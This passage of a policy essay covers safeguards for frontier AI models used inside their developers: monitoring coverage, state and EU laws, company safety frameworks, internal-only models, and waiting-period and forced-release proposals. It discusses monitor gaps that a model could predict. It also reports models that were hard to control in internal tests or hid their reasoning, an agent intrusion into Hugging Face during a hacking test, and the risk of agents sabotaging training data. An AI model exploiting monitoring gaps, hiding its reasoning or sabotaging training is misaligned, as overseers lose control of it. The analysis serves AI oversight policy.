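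Coverage is a better guide. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a classifier checks only half of the model's activity and stops 90% of the harmful acts in that half. If harmful acts are spread evenly, 55% of them get through. Improving the classifier to stop 99% of the harmful acts in the activity it checks would reduce that only to 50.5%, while extending the original classifier to 95% of activity would reduce it to 14.5%. If the company had spent 40 units building the classifier for customers and needed 2 more to extend it, internal use would account for less than 5% of the spending on the classifier and perhaps most of the benefit.

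Harmful acts may be concentrated where monitoring is weakest. An insider who knows which tool has no filter will use that one, and thezvi notes that a model with enough knowledge of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring. A company can reduce this problem by checking a small random share of all activity, including activity it considers harmless. Anthropic's inconsistent 0.02% sample of all traffic might catch a behavior that occurs thousands of times, but it would almost certainly miss a single act.

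### Rare catastrophes

The worst harms from public release and internal use have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability from past cases. In the first example, with k at 0.05 in both channels, making internal risk ten times larger or smaller moves the best split by only 23 units out of 100. A company could therefore be badly wrong about the risks and still choose a tolerable split, but it could not use such estimates to justify choosing 60% over 70%.

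Uncertainty also doesn't justify an even split. Suppose external risk is 100 and a company thinks internal risk is equally likely to be ten times as large (1,000) or a tenth as large (10). These possibilities don't cancel out, because the average internal risk is 505. The best split is then about 66 to 34 in favour of internal safeguards, which leaves an average risk of 37, compared with 50 for an even split. A small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh a large chance of a modest one. This applies to new biological weapons as well as to rogue agents, so it favours internal safeguards only if the company has some reason to think the worst internal outcomes are worse or more likely than the worst external ones.

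A company may also be wrong about whether its safeguards work at all. In the earlier example, internal risk is 1,000 and external risk is 100. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the model can evade every internal safeguard, then on average 200 units of internal risk remain whatever the company spends. The best split is about 71 to 29, almost the same as before, but the total remaining risk rises from 52 to 246. Filters and monitors cannot reduce more than four-fifths of that total. The company could reduce that part only by giving the model less access, using it less, or not running it until researchers understood it better.

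Jurkovic and colleagues attributed the low risk in mid-2026 mainly to the models' limited abilities. That protection will weaken as models improve, however a company divides its budget.

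## Laws, company policies and proposals that set when safeguards apply

AI companies are only partly free to choose when to apply safeguards, because laws and their own published policies attach duties to particular events, most often release. California, New York and the EU have added duties that can apply before release, but these mostly involve assessing and reporting risks, and leave the choice of safeguards to the company.

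| Rule | Event that triggers the duty | Does internal use count? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Giving a third party access, for the public report; "extensive" internal use, for the risk review | For some duties |
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the market or putting a system into service | Disputed |
| US framework for early government access | An approaching release | Not on what is publicly known |
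| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | A serious incident outside structured testing | Partly |

### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act that December. Kwon and Casper compared the two as they stood in January 2026 and found their provisions on internal use nearly identical. Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model that stays inside the company.

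Some other duties don't depend on release. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must review their assessments when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Every quarter, they must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

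Neither law defines "extensively". The word presumably covers daily use by a whole engineering department but not a week's trial by ten people. OpenAI's hacking tests are harder to classify because they involved tens of thousands of agents but hardly any staff. They look extensive if measured by computing time, but not if measured by the number of employees using the model.

The companies also decide which changes to a model are big enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything until the next quarterly summary. The regulator gets that summary without the test data behind it, and neither law provides an independent way to check the summary.

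New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California's gives them 15 days, though both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law also requires large developers to register with the state, while California's protects employees who report safety concerns.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from the same period, would ban developers from deploying a model without complying with its requirements. It defines "deploy" as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not affect a model that never left the company. The government could request code, training data and weights from any covered developer, but it would first have to know that the model existed.

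### Whether the EU AI Act reaches internal use

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but lawyers disagree about whether those duties cover a model that its developer uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary by Matteo Pistillo, calls this an open question.

The Act arguably covers internal use. Article 2 applies it to companies that put AI systems into service, which Article 3 defines as including supply "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives a coding agent to staff in its European offices seems to fit this definition.

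The Act treats an AI model and the system built around it separately, and Article 2 covers models only when a company places them on the market. Kwon and Casper address this limit by citing Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles. Under Recital 97, if a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A model with tools and company accounts probably counts as part of such a system. Pistillo adds that the European Commission's guidelines list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market.

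The same recital can also support the case against coverage, because it exempts a developer's own model from the duties for models if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. However, under the recital, models with systemic risk, the Act's term for possible large-scale harm from the most capable models, should always be subject to the relevant duties.

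The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service (Article 2(8)), and systems and models developed and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (Article 2(6)). A company could argue that a model that helps its researchers falls under the scientific research exception. Kwon and Casper reply that speeding up the development of a commercial model is product research rather than pure science. Pistillo similarly concludes that internal use could trigger the Act unless its only purpose is scientific research, but that testing and development before internal deployment are arguably outside it.

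There is a fairly strong case that the Act covers an agent that engineers in Europe use every day. The case is much weaker for an automated hacking test in an American data centre, because the test may count as development and it isn't clear how courts will interpret "in the Union". If the model will never be released, the Act may therefore not cover the kind of internal use that did the most damage in 2026.

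Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, agree to assess and reduce systemic risk from models heading for release "along the entire model lifecycle", and to continue development only if they judge the risk acceptable. A hacking test could therefore come under the Code if the developer planned to sell the model in Europe, but not if it planned to keep the model in house.

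European regulators also learn less about internal use than about public release. They receive a detailed report on a model when the company places it on the market. Before that, they mainly have the company's safety framework, which the Code describes as high-level. But signatories must report serious incidents at any stage.

### US government access and the kill switch bill

The US government's newest arrangement applies shortly before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. That period can't begin for a model with no release date. However, The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework,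 so it may have rules on internal use that outsiders don't know about.

The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, but the government has powers that go beyond a voluntary framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all customers until 1 July, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

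That bill is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced on 23 July. According to Lieu's office, it would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after a "covered incident". The sponsors cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. However, Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

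The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) exempts incidents during testing. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the definition of a loss of control contains the same exception. Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical intrusion would not appear to trigger the emergency powers.

The Department of Homeland Security could argue that the incident isn't exempt from reporting, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were not one. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without that limit, and ExploitGym was clearly a structured test. Congress could close the gap by exempting an incident only if its effects stay inside the test environment. Developers could still let a model misbehave in a sandbox without filing a federal report each time.

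The bill's coverage also depends partly on release, because it applies only to companies that make their technology available to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic would be covered because of their products, and might then have to maintain the ability to shut down costly internal-only models too. A company that had built an equally powerful model but sold nothing would be exempt.

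### What the companies' own policies require

Company policies also put more emphasis on release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 developers as of December 2025. All 12 include safeguards for deployment, while only eight include conditions for halting development. These counts don't measure how strict the policies are.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" must have security controls while it is in development and safeguards against severe harm before deployment. A model that reaches "Critical" must have those safeguards during development as well, "irrespective of deployment plans".

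In biology, OpenAI's framework rates a model High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI could therefore internally use a model that might coach a novice through making a known weapon. The framework would require protection against theft, but it wouldn't require a filter against misuse until release. That may be reasonable for a small team of vetted researchers, but it would be a poor rule for a large pool of contractors like the one at Anthropic.

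Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate capability levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment. At the higher of its two research levels, a model could replace any team of Google researchers working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost. In version 3.0, introduced in September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the research levels. For misuse, the review comes before external launch. This division makes sense because a model that automates research can be dangerous even if no customer uses it.

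Anthropic's policy is harder to describe because it changes so often. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 29 April and 8 July 2026, ending with version 3.4. Its August risk report describes a review process before internal deployment and assesses an unreleased model alongside Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore doesn't wait for release to assess a model, but it revises its policy so often that it could also weaken it fairly quickly.

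One of Anthropic's thresholds, the doubling of the pace of AI progress, applies to its research as a whole. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this judgment on how fast its work was advancing and on the models it expected to build, not on its current ones. In the safety document for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, but a rule that relied only on tests of the latest released model would have missed the change.

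### Models that release rules never reach

Rules triggered by release can miss extensive internal use, as with Model 2, the internal-only model in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic used it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains but doesn't intend to release.

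Without a release, Model 2 triggers neither a public transparency report in California nor early access for the US government. California's duties for models used "extensively" inside a company probably do apply, since Model 2 is used "heavily", but the resulting summary is confidential. The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic included it in its own risk report.

Customers can't use Model 2, but some of its flaws could carry over to a later product if Anthropic trains that product on data Model 2 generated. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Policies based on capability thresholds depend on such tests. After a model is released, outside researchers and millions of users can help find what the tests missed.

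Internal-only models may become more common. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Mills reported that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. The companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

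These accounts are anonymous, and the people who gave them disagreed about whether the problems could be fixed. They also feared more than misuse by customers. Some models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced had shown signs of hiding their reasoning. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Less than a week later, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. While the pause lasts, any new frontier model Anthropic builds will in practice be internal-only, whatever the company's long-term plans. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic has also delayed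 the full internal deployment of one frontier model, so it is now restricting internal use as well as release.

### Checks and reports before internal use

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed in 2025 that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use. A company would test a model for dangerous capabilities and scheming before its staff could use it, and set rules on who could use it and for what.

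The main drawback of testing models before staff use them is delay, which depends on how often the company has to repeat the tests. Suppose a research team gets an improved version of a model every two weeks and a thorough test takes three days. Testing every version would keep staff from using the latest one for about a fifth of the time. The company could skip tests for minor updates, but then it would have to decide what counts as minor, as it already does under the state laws.

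Allowing more time for early checks also wouldn't prevent harm during the checks themselves. The Hugging Face intrusion happened during a capability test, so a rule requiring such tests before staff use would have led OpenAI to run one but wouldn't have prevented the attack. Safeguards need to cover both the tests and the training that comes before them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company had long supported required risk assessments for "commercially released models". He now wants a federal law that would also require companies to assess risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. The assessment would have to cover alignment, monitoring and security. To do this properly before the training runs of May 2026, OpenAI would have had to examine how agents could reach the internet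 and who was monitoring them, though it might still have missed the route through the package service.

Amodei would also let the government block training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supports this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still immature, but prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

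Another proposal would build on the reports companies already have to write. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out a single format meant to meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice. Whenever a company starts internal use of a substantially more capable or riskier model, it would write a report arguing that the use is safe. The report could generally cover just the most capable or riskiest internal model, which limits the work. The company would give most information about insider threats only to regulators, since publishing it could help an insider.

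This proposal probably takes the least work, because a company with good records already has much of the material. It also doesn't necessarily slow research. But the company writes the report about itself, and even an honest company can get it wrong if it doesn't know about its gaps, as Anthropic didn't know about its unfiltered contractor traffic in February.

Reports and checks need not replace legal liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that compliance with a new law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Liability does not depend on whether a model has been released. If an agent damages another company's servers during a developer's internal test, that company can sue, but it has to find out whose agent it was.

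### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

Amodei's proposed law also includes a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could extend the period substantially. The wait is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement from running out of control, with each model building a better one before people understand the previous one.

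Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and suggests an optimistic assumption that self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would then total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months for six waits of 60 to 90 days.

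The real delay would probably be shorter than these totals because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. Lifland's forecasts, which are medians with wide uncertainty, allow for this kind of effect. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
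|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

By comparison, Lifland estimates that Anthropic postponing its next big training run once, by at least six weeks, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The company's other research continues in the meantime. A fairly short wait repeated for every model can therefore slow progress more than a single long one.

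The postponement still had value as a safeguard. Amodei credits it with helping Anthropic move more staff to security and find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reports. A waiting period could help in the same way if the company uses it to test the new model and repair its defences, but requiring a wait doesn't guarantee that the company will do this work.

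A company that waits while others don't loses ground to its competitors. Amodei describes even a six-week delay as "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would impose the same delay on all of them, but not on developers in other countries. Lifland thinks the risk can't be made very small without many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

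A waiting period also restricts only one kind of internal use. Under Anthropic's version, the company could use a new model for hacking tests or safety research on its first day. Allowing these uses makes the wait less burdensome, but it also means the wait would not have helped stop the Hugging Face intrusion.

It can be hard to tell which work is restricted. If the new model fixes a fault in a research cluster, the next model may finish training sooner, so a regulator might count the repair as help with building the next model, even if the engineer who asked for it considered it maintenance. People could also dispute the starting date, because a company can keep retraining a model after the main training run.

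### Patel's amendment

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, likes the waiting period but proposes also barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days (*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, 2026).

Without forced release, Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. Releasing a model takes work that doesn't help a company build the next one, such as building customer interfaces, doing legal reviews and training the model for office tasks. As AI research speeds up, the company gives up more progress for each hour it spends on that work. A leading company may conclude that it can earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current model. It may also fear a public backlash if each release threatens another group of jobs. Forced release would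 let outsiders see what the companies have, help developers learn from alignment problems in real use, and make it harder for one company to pull far ahead in secret.

Patel doesn't want companies to release models without safeguards. They could take time to build filters against weapons and cyberattacks, and the public version could even refuse to do advanced AI research. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos to build its successor only if Fable, the version with stricter blocks, had been available to the public.

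#### Whether public safety is a subset of successor safety

The amendment is based on the premise that any problem a company must solve before public release is one it must also solve before letting a model build its successor. If so, forced release adds little safety work, because the company has to do that work anyway. But some safeguards appear to be necessary for only one of the two uses.

| Safeguard | Public release | Building a successor |
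|---|---|---|
| Training the model to act as its developer intends | Needed | Needed, probably to a higher standard |
| Monitoring for deception and attempts to escape | Needed for agents | Needed |
| Filters that can withstand many strangers seeking help with weapons | Needed | Much less important with a small, vetted team |
| Account checks and bans | Needed | Mostly unnecessary |
| Protection of training data and code from sabotage | Already in place or irrelevant to most customers | Essential |

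The two sets of problems only partly overlap. For example, a model that reliably does what its user wants, even when the user wants a biological weapon, is far too dangerous to sell without strong filters. But a small group of trustworthy researchers might still be able to use it to improve training code in a sealed, closely monitored environment.

Patel argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, nobody can trust them to catch rogue agents poisoning the training data. This is a reasonable warning about the company's general competence, but the tasks differ. A weapons filter screens conversations for dangerous subjects, and users may try to evade it. A sabotage monitor has to detect harmful changes that a model may have disguised as ordinary code. A company could be good at one task and bad at the other. Anthropic later found in tests that its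 customer classifiers would have blocked the Mythos 5 attack but its new offline monitors would have missed it.

If a company holds back a model because it deceives people or escapes from tests, the company also has a strong reason not to let it build a successor. That conclusion doesn't follow if the concern is that strangers might misuse the model. Mills's article includes both kinds of concern, but Anthropic's stated condition for resuming general release is better misuse classifiers. That condition addresses misuse, the concern for which Patel's premise is weakest.

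#### The costs of forced release

A rule that ties research to release could also encourage companies to release models too soon. Suppose a company must wait 90 days after releasing a model before using it to build a successor, and it needs 150 days to build good weapons filters. If it releases the model when the filters are ready, it can start building the successor on day 240. If it releases the model on day 60 with half-finished filters, it can start on day 150, three months earlier, but at a risk to public safety.

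Patel would presumably answer that release should require adequate filters, and a law could set a minimum standard. That standard would matter as much as the 90 days. If no filter could make a model safe to sell, the rule would effectively ban using it to build a successor. Patel might welcome that, but competing companies would have a strong incentive to dispute the standard.

Release would also give up some secrecy, since rivals and foreign governments could study the model and perhaps use it in their own research. To limit this, Patel would have the public version refuse frontier AI research. This would help, but users then couldn't test the ability that matters most for building a successor. They also wouldn't see how the model behaves with access to the developer's training code. Three months of ordinary public use could therefore reveal rather little about whether the model would sabotage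 a training run, even if it revealed a lot about whether the model lies or ignores instructions.

A law's effect on safety research depends on how strictly it defines building a successor model. New methods for making models honest are part of building the next model, so a strict definition could stop researchers from using their best model to develop them. A loose one would let a company label much of its capability research as safety work. Amodei's version restricts work that enhances capabilities, which leaves more room for safety research but requires someone to decide what each project is for.

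Forced release is easier to verify than a simple waiting period because anyone can see when a model went on sale. Outside scrutiny of the public model would also give regulators more information. But the public can't see whether the company is using the model for research before the 90 days are up, or using a more capable variant that it never released.

An inspector would need access to the company's records to find out. Amodei's proposed law would require every frontier company to give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, and Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR. Evaluators could compare the dates of training runs with the logs of which models wrote the code. But they would have to sample from an enormous number of agent tasks and depend on the company to show them every model it was running.
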